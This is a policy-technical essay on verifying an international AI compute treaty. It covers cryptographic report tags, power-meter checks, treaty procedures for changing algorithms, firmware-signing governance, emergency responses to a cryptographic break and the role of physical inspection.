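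A real system would use a prime slightly above 2¹²⁸. A 1,000-byte report then fills 63 blocks of up to 16 bytes, and a forger's chance of success is at most 63 in 2¹²⁸, or about 1 in 5 × 10³⁶. More computing power doesn't improve those odds. At 16 bytes of fresh key per report, inspectors would have to load only about 842 kilobytes into each accelerator for its six years of service.

The method's main limitation is that anyone who can check a tag can also forge one. The inspectorate can use a tag to confirm that a report came from the chip, but can't use it to prove to a neutral state that the inspectorate didn't invent the report. The chip could instead calculate a separate tag for each of seven recipients, who would each have their own keys. A dishonest recipient could then forge only one of the seven tags. This would take about 5.9 megabytes of keys per accelerator, and all the recipients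 would have to guard their keys until they had checked the reports and recorded the hourly root.

The chip must never use the same *b* twice. If it uses the same *b* to tag the report (12, 7) with 63 and the report (13, 7) with 68, subtracting the tags reveals that *k* is 5. As with LMS, an owner might cause reuse deliberately. The owner could also open the chip and read the keys, which no mathematical guarantee prevents.

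A random number generator with a planted weakness could make every key predictable, so each side should supply its own random numbers and the chip should add the two sets. The keys are then safe as long as at least one set is random and secret. Many internet connections already use Wegman-Carter tags, but they usually calculate *b* with a cipher to save key material, so those tags are only as secure as the cipher.

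Wegman-Carter tags therefore suit reports that a few known recipients check soon after receiving them. The tags would be a useful second layer alongside ordinary signatures, which the parties still need for firmware and for evidence that outsiders can check.

### Checking reports against power use

A state that forges a chip's reports can't change how much electricity the chip used. An H100 uses up to 700 watts when busy and perhaps 100 watts when idle. Suppose one of the treaty's 100 data centres has 10,000 accelerators, and the state reports that 1,000 of them are idle when they are really working at full power on an illegal training run. If the other 9,000 are busy, the data centre's accelerators would use about 6.4 megawatts if the report were true, but they use 7. A meter accurate to 1 per cent would easily detect the difference.

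The state could spread the 1,000 chips over all 100 sites. Each site would then use only about 6 extra kilowatts, or 0.1 per cent, which the same meter would not detect. A meter on every rack would detect this, because a rack of 32 accelerators with ten secretly busy uses about a third more power than the reports imply. Training across many sites would also create traffic between them, which the network taps should record.

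Power readings are much less useful if the state admits that the chips were busy but lies about what they were doing, because a lawful job and an illegal one can use the same amount of electricity. Large training runs often have a recognisable rhythm, as thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results. Readings taken many times a second could reveal this rhythm, but an operator can smooth it out by running useless calculations during the pauses. To support a false story, the state would also have to invent inputs and outputs that match the fingerprints from the network taps, which requires breaking the hash function as well as the signature scheme.

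The meters must not depend on the cryptography they are checking. If the meters sign their readings with the same scheme as the chips, a forger can change both. Inspectors could protect the readings with Wegman-Carter tags, seal the meters, and compare the totals with the electricity supplier's records. The inspected state may control the supplier, so these records are useful mainly for finding inconsistencies.

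These checks help only against forgery. A rival that secretly decrypts stolen records uses its own computers and electricity, so the inspectors' meters at the treaty's data centres would show nothing unusual.

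## Treaty rules for changing cryptography and for emergencies

Replacing a weak algorithm takes legal authority as well as engineering. If a treaty's main text required ML-DSA signatures, the parties would have to amend the treaty to use anything else, and each would normally have to ratify the amendment. In the United States, ratification needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. The parties can avoid this by listing the algorithms in a technical annex that a joint body can change. Similarly, some internet standards bodies publish a protocol in one document and its algorithms in another so that they can update the algorithms separately, according to the NIST white paper *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (Barker, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

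### How earlier treaties made technical changes

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV* sets out a slow way to change the treaty and a faster one. A full amendment fails if a single state votes against it, and it takes effect only after every state that voted for it has ratified it. Administrative and technical changes to the annexes follow the faster route. The Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has 90 days to make a recommendation. If it recommends the change and no state objects within another 90 days, the change passes and normally takes effect 180 days after the official notice, so the process takes about a year. If any state objects, the conference of all member states decides at its next session, by a two-thirds majority if necessary.

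The best-known use of this route followed the 2018 poisonings in England with Novichok, a nerve agent that the convention did not list. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of chemicals on 16 October 2018. The Council recommended the change in January 2019, but one state objected (Canada Treaty Series, *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling*, 2023). That state was Russia, which changed its position after the others accepted its proposal to list further chemicals (Arms Control Association, *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*). The conference adopted both proposals on 27 November 2019, and they took effect on 7 June 2020, 600 days after the first proposal (OPCW, *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1*, 2019).

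National laws can lag further behind. A change to the rules on transfers of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison, took effect in October 1999. OPCW's *Amendments to National Implementing Legislation* (2000) reported the following January that several states were still amending their laws and that Finland was the first to give notice that it had finished. The parties to an AI treaty could avoid this delay if their national laws referred to "the annex as it now stands" instead of copying the list of algorithms.

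The *Montreal Protocol* of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, lets its parties "adjust" how quickly they cut chemicals already on its lists. An adjustment can bind even a state that voted against it. The parties must receive proposals at least six months before the meeting that decides on them. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes majorities of both developing and developed countries. Most of the adjustments adopted on 7 December 1995 took effect on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996).

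Adding a new group of chemicals to the Montreal Protocol requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The Kigali Amendment, which added refrigerants called hydrofluorocarbons, took more than two years to come into force. An AI treaty could list reserve algorithms from the start, so that bringing one into use would only require changing a date.

New START, the 2010 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, let a two-party commission change its protocol and annexes as long as substantive rights and obligations stayed the same (Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation, *Bilateral Consultative Commission*, 2010). The commission's agreement on equipment for detecting tampering is dated 21 September 2012, less than 20 months after the treaty took effect (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2010), but the public record doesn't show when talks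 on the equipment began.

| Procedure | Who can stop a change | Example | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, technical change | One state can force a vote, and more than a third of those voting can defeat it | Novichok agents | 600 days from proposal to effect |
| Montreal Protocol, adjustment | More than a third of those voting, or half of either group of countries | Changes adopted in 1995 | 8 months from adoption, after at least 6 months' notice |
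| Montreal Protocol, amendment | Any state can decline to be bound | Kigali Amendment | 26 months from adoption |
| New START, commission agreement | Either party | Tamper detection equipment | Under 20 months from the treaty's start |

A two-party commission is quick only while both parties want it to work. Russia postponed a meeting of the New START commission in November 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty three months later. Matters labelled technical can still become political. In 2000 Russia's parliament refused to let START II, an earlier nuclear treaty, take effect until the United States ratified missile defence agreements that another consultative commission had reached in 1997 (U.S. Senate's *Senate Executive Report 111-6*), and the treaty never took effect.

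Even the fastest of these procedures is too slow for a sudden cryptographic break. On the Novichok timetable, the million accelerators in our example treaty would sign about 14.4 billion reports before the parties could legally require a new scheme. The treaty therefore needs both an annex that the parties can change in ordinary years and a separate emergency power.

| Level | What it contains | Who can change it | Time |
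|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty text | Inspection rights, secrecy lifetimes, minimum security, who may authorise updates | The parties, by ratification | Years |
| Technical annex | Approved and reserve algorithms, key sizes, start and end dates | A joint commission, with a vote if consensus fails | 6–12 months |
| Emergency order | Suspension of an approved algorithm and use of a reserve one | A standing technical panel | Days |

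Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can demand a challenge inspection of another state's sites. The convention excludes its detailed rules on these inspections from the faster route for making changes. An AI treaty should do the same for the entries in the top row. Replacing a cryptographic commitment that hides its data with one that leaks them could look like a technical change, but it would expose secrets that a state expected to keep when it joined the treaty.

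### What agility requires of chips and protocols

A legal right to change algorithms is useless if the chips can't run the new ones. The ability to replace an algorithm without rebuilding the system around it, called crypto-agility, has been rare in practice. Barker and colleagues report that the move from Triple DES, an old cipher, to AES took 23 years.

Each protocol message should identify its algorithm, because otherwise every change of algorithm requires a new version of the protocol. Engineers should introduce a new algorithm well before the old one fails, and they need a way to see which devices have switched. Data fields and memory should leave room for much larger keys and signatures. A treaty that keeps SLH-DSA in reserve would need space in every report format for a signature of about 30 kilobytes.

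Chips are harder to make agile, because nobody can change their circuits or boot code. Barker and colleagues therefore want the startup signature scheme to be strong enough for the device's whole life, and suggest the most conservative version of any function that engineers can't update. They also describe a "crypto gateway", a separate device that applies new cryptography to an old system's traffic. In a data centre, a gateway could add a strong signature to reports from obsolete chips. But the signature would prove only that the gateway had received the reports, so inspectors would also have to guard the cable between it and the chips.

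The annex should set separate dates for making new records and for checking old ones. Barker and colleagues give the example of a system that refuses to encrypt new files with Triple DES but can still decrypt old ones. Similarly, a treaty archive would reject new ECDSA signatures after a certain date but keep the software to check old ones that have valid timestamps.

The parties would need to test a switch in practice, because specifications alone don't show that it will work. Before a new generation of accelerators enters service, inspectors could choose 1,000 at random and order that they use the reserve algorithm for a week. Repeating the drill every year would reveal missing software, too little memory and staff who had forgotten the procedure. The parties would have to leave the reserve firmware in place after each drill so that it didn't fall out of date.

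### Attacks through updates and fallbacks

An update channel that can replace a chip's signature algorithm can also install rogue firmware on every accelerator at once. But nobody can repair an algorithm fixed in silicon. For hardware that will be used for six years, the best compromise is a small, permanent startup program that checks hash-based signatures, with everything else open to update.

Agility also creates a risk of downgrade attacks, in which an attacker forces a system to use a weaker algorithm. For example, a chip and the inspectorate might begin each connection by listing the schemes they support, then use the strongest one they share. If the chip lists ML-DSA and ECDSA, a state that controls the network can delete ML-DSA from the list. Both sides then settle on ECDSA, whose signatures the state can forge with a quantum computer. The usual defence is to authenticate the whole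 negotiation so that the two sides can detect the deletion. Barker and colleagues warn that this protection must be at least as strong as the schemes it protects. If the negotiation is authenticated with ECDSA, the state can forge those signatures and hide the deletion.

A treaty can avoid the problem by leaving no choice of algorithms to negotiate. The annex would name one permitted set of algorithms for each date, and the inspectorate would reject everything else. Chips should also reject firmware older than a minimum version recorded in their fuses, because an attacker could otherwise reinstall an old version with a known flaw.

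A state might also claim, as a pretext, that the new signature module had failed in 20,000 chips and ask inspectors to accept the old signatures during repairs. The treaty should require physical inspection of those chips instead, so that a breakdown never leads to weaker cryptography.

False alarms could have a similar effect. A state that had secretly broken the reserve algorithm might spread doubts about the main one to make everyone switch. An emergency order based on suspicion should therefore require both signatures. The parties should drop the main algorithm only after confirming that it has failed.

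### Who should authorise an update

No single company or government should be able to update the chips alone. For verification mechanisms that can also disable chips, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, and the same reasoning applies to firmware updates. Cankaya doubts that states will trust commercial vendors to withstand foreign governments, or even their own, and does not want to rely on a single chain of trust.

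Suppose the United States, China and three neutral states each hold a firmware signing key. New firmware needs signatures from both main parties and at least one neutral state. Joint signing would work as follows:

1. The manufacturer gives all five signers the source code, under guard if it is secret.
2. Each signer compiles the code on its own computers. The results must match exactly, so that nobody signs a program that differs from the code they reviewed.
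3. Each signer that approves signs a message containing the program's hash, version number, chip model and start date.
4. The archive includes that message in its next hourly root. This exposes any attempt to send special firmware to a few chips.
5. The chip's permanent startup code checks that it has the required signatures and that the version number is high enough. It then runs the program.
6. Inspectors try the update on 1,000 chips before releasing it to the rest.

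Three LMS signatures of the size Caliptra uses would take up less than five kilobytes. The chip also needs a fused hash of the list of approved signers, with spare entries in case a neutral state withdraws.

This arrangement makes theft much less useful. Suppose a spy agency has a 5 per cent chance of stealing any one signing key during a chip's life. If new firmware needed only the two main parties' signatures, either party would have a 5 per cent chance of stealing the other's key and so being able to issue rogue firmware. If it must also steal at least one of three neutral keys, the chance falls to about 0.7 per cent. This assumes that the thefts are independent and that no neutral state cooperates with the thief.

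Alternatively, the signers could divide a single signing key into shares. The chip would then check only one signature, and the group could change its members without changing the chips. But a simple version must rebuild the key on one machine, which could keep a copy. Methods that avoid rebuilding the key are slow and complicated for hash-based signatures. A separate signature from each signer is easier for rival states to inspect.

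If both main parties have a veto, a state that is exploiting a flaw could refuse to sign the repair. The parties can largely prevent this by signing the reserve firmware in advance, before anyone knows which algorithm will fail. Activating it in an emergency could then require approval from any three of the five signers. Neither main party could block the repair alone, and any three signers could install only code that both main parties had already approved.

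### An emergency procedure

The treaty should define in advance what counts as an emergency. Otherwise, a state that benefits from a broken scheme could spend months disputing whether the break is serious.

| Trigger | Evidence needed | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Published attack | A successful forgery or, if the full attack is too expensive to run, a working attack on a smaller version and an agreed cost estimate | Full freeze if the attack could be practical within a year, otherwise an ordinary annex change |
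| Quantum computation | The solution to a public elliptic-curve challenge too large for ordinary computers | Immediate end to any remaining use of quantum-vulnerable schemes |
| Confidential warning | None for the first 30 days, then a private demonstration | Limited freeze, which lapses after 30 days without a demonstration |

A state can demonstrate an attack without revealing how it works. For a signature scheme, panel members from each side generate a new key pair, choose a random message, and give the state only the message and the public key. If the state returns a valid signature on that message, it can forge signatures. For encryption, the panel sends an encrypted random number and asks for the number back. For a hash function, the panel asks for two different files with the same hash that both begin with text the panel has just chosen. These tests would let a state back up a confidential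 warning that its rivals could not otherwise check.

A standing panel of nine cryptographers, three from each main party and three from neutral states, could judge the evidence. If six votes are enough to confirm a break, neither main party can block a finding that all the other members support.

If a break were confirmed, states could not delete logs or stored network traffic, move or scrap accelerators, or endorse new keys with the broken scheme. They also could not start training runs that need approval under the treaty (those between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations in the draft by Scher and colleagues). Work already in progress could continue. Nobody could use a report signed only with the broken scheme to prove a violation or to clear a state of one.

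Physical inspection would temporarily replace the lost evidence. The example treaty covers 125,000 servers with eight accelerators each. Inspectors would visit a random sample of servers, compare serial numbers and seals with the installation records, follow cables to the network taps, and read sealed power meters by eye. As with the sampled records, 3,200 checks would probably find a problem if one server in a thousand were missing or altered. At half an hour each, the checks would take 1,600 hours, or one working week for 40 teams, excluding travel.

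Inspectors can't tell from these visits what a chip computed, so they would continue to test random samples of stored traffic against the taps' fingerprints. Breaking the chips' signature scheme doesn't affect the hash function used to make the fingerprints, but the taps must authenticate their messages with a different scheme, or a forger could replace the fingerprints too.

The switch to new signatures will also produce innocent errors. Cankaya calls for an agreed series of steps, each disclosing more than the last, that reliably shows whether an anomaly was a technical fault or cheating. A failed signature check might lead first to a second report, then to a visit, and finally to a joint examination of the chip. Baker and colleagues mention that a treaty could treat refusing a visit as a violation in itself.

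Normal checks should resume at each site once every chip there has a new key and the random inspections have found no unexplained changes. The emergency powers should expire after 180 days unless the panel renews them. Since an emergency gives inspectors more access, a state might otherwise invent or prolong one to look inside its rival's data centres.

### A signature break in March 2041

In our example treaty, the third generation of accelerators enters service at the start of 2041. Suppose they sign reports with both ECDSA and ML-DSA, as Caliptra does. Each chip also has a spare SLH-DSA identity key, and the firmware signers use LMS. Suppose too that a quantum computer has been able to break ECDSA since 2036. On 4 March 2041, university researchers publish a way to forge an ML-DSA signature in a day on a large ordinary computer.

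| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | One party raises the alarm, and the freeze begins |
| 3 | The researchers forge signatures for new keys from both sides' panel members, and the panel confirms the break |
| 4 | Three signers activate the reserve firmware, and the archive renews its timestamps early |
| 5 | The first 1,000 chips switch to SLH-DSA, using their spare keys to endorse new signing keys |
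| 7–28 | Inspectors visit 3,200 random servers a week |
| 21 | The last chips switch, and sites that pass inspection begin returning to normal |
| 90 | The panel finishes reviewing older reports |

In the first 21 days, the fleet would produce up to about 500 million reports that ML-DSA could no longer authenticate. The review also has to cover reports from before the announcement, because somebody may have found the attack earlier and kept it secret. Timestamps show that those reports existed at the time, but a state could have forged each one when it was due. Inspectors would therefore compare a sample of the previous year's reports with power readings and stored traffic, so the freeze on deletion has to start immediately.

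If the chips had no spare key, inspectors would have to re-enrol every chip in person. This would keep 40 teams busy until December 2041, and other teams would have to do the random checks. With 120 teams, re-enrolment would take 13 weeks. If the chips had signed every report with both ML-DSA and SLH-DSA from the start, the reports would have remained valid throughout, and the parties could have replaced ML-DSA on an ordinary schedule.

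### Whether states should have to disclose breaks

A treaty could require parties to disclose any practical attack they discover on an algorithm in the annex. This would give the other parties time to change schemes, but governments would probably resist. A secret break is a valuable source of intelligence, and disclosing it would lead rivals to replace the algorithm in systems unrelated to the treaty. Disclosure could also reveal how advanced a state's researchers are.

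National rules on software flaws already show this reluctance. Neither the US system nor the Chinese one requires the government to tell a rival about a flaw. The United States has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose flaws that its agencies find, and the process lets agencies keep some secret. Since 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their products to the government within two days.

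A narrower duty would be easier for states to accept. A state that developed a practical attack would have 60 days to tell the panel which algorithm to replace and to pass the panel's test. It could keep the method secret. States have some reason to comply, because they rely on the same algorithms and their rival may find the same attack. But a state that used different algorithms for its own secrets would have much less reason to do so.

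Nobody could verify compliance with the duty, since knowledge of an attack may exist only in a document locked in a safe. An honest state might give up an advantage that a dishonest one kept. The duty would be more useful for private companies, which employ many people who might report a violation. Each government could require its AI companies to notify both the panel and its own intelligence agency, although the agencies would probably object. The narrow duty is worth including, but the parties should choose their algorithms and inspections assuming that somebody will violate it.

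### How much to rely on physical inspection

If cryptography can fail without warning, the parties could instead rely mainly on guards and inspectors throughout the treaty. A mathematical discovery that breaks the cryptography would not let anyone through a locked door or restore a server that had been removed. Cankaya treats physical security as a prerequisite for verification, including continuous monitoring of who enters a data centre and what equipment they touch.

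The cost depends heavily on the number of guard posts. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five people, so two posts at each of the treaty's 100 data centres would need 1,000 people. At an assumed $150,000 each, they would cost $150 million a year. Over six years, that would be about 3 per cent of the chips' price. Ten posts per site would cost about 15 per cent, more than the 10 per cent Cankaya allows for the whole verification system. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to train large models across many data centres with little loss of efficiency. Spreading the same chips over 1,000 smaller sites would raise the cost to about 29 per cent, even with only two posts at each.

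Intrusiveness is probably a greater obstacle than money. Inspectors who spend years near military machines may learn the site's layout, staff and working hours, and a hostile government could recruit them as spies. Cankaya wants to eliminate manual inspection where possible, partly to protect confidentiality and partly because automated checks will have to screen millions of workloads a day. New START allowed each side only 18 on-site inspections a year, far less access than permanent guards or weekly visits to 100 sites would require.

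Access can also end suddenly. The United States and Russia paused New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In the same situation, an AI treaty that relied mainly on visits would have lost most of its evidence, while signed reports and network taps would have kept working.

The treaty should therefore rely permanently on physical inspection to show that the declared chips, cables and meters are present and intact, which is what inspection does best. Two guard posts per site and occasional random visits would be enough for that in ordinary years. Cryptography is much better suited to checking what the chips computed. To be ready for an emergency, the parties would also need at least 40 trained teams, with visas and access rights agreed in advance.
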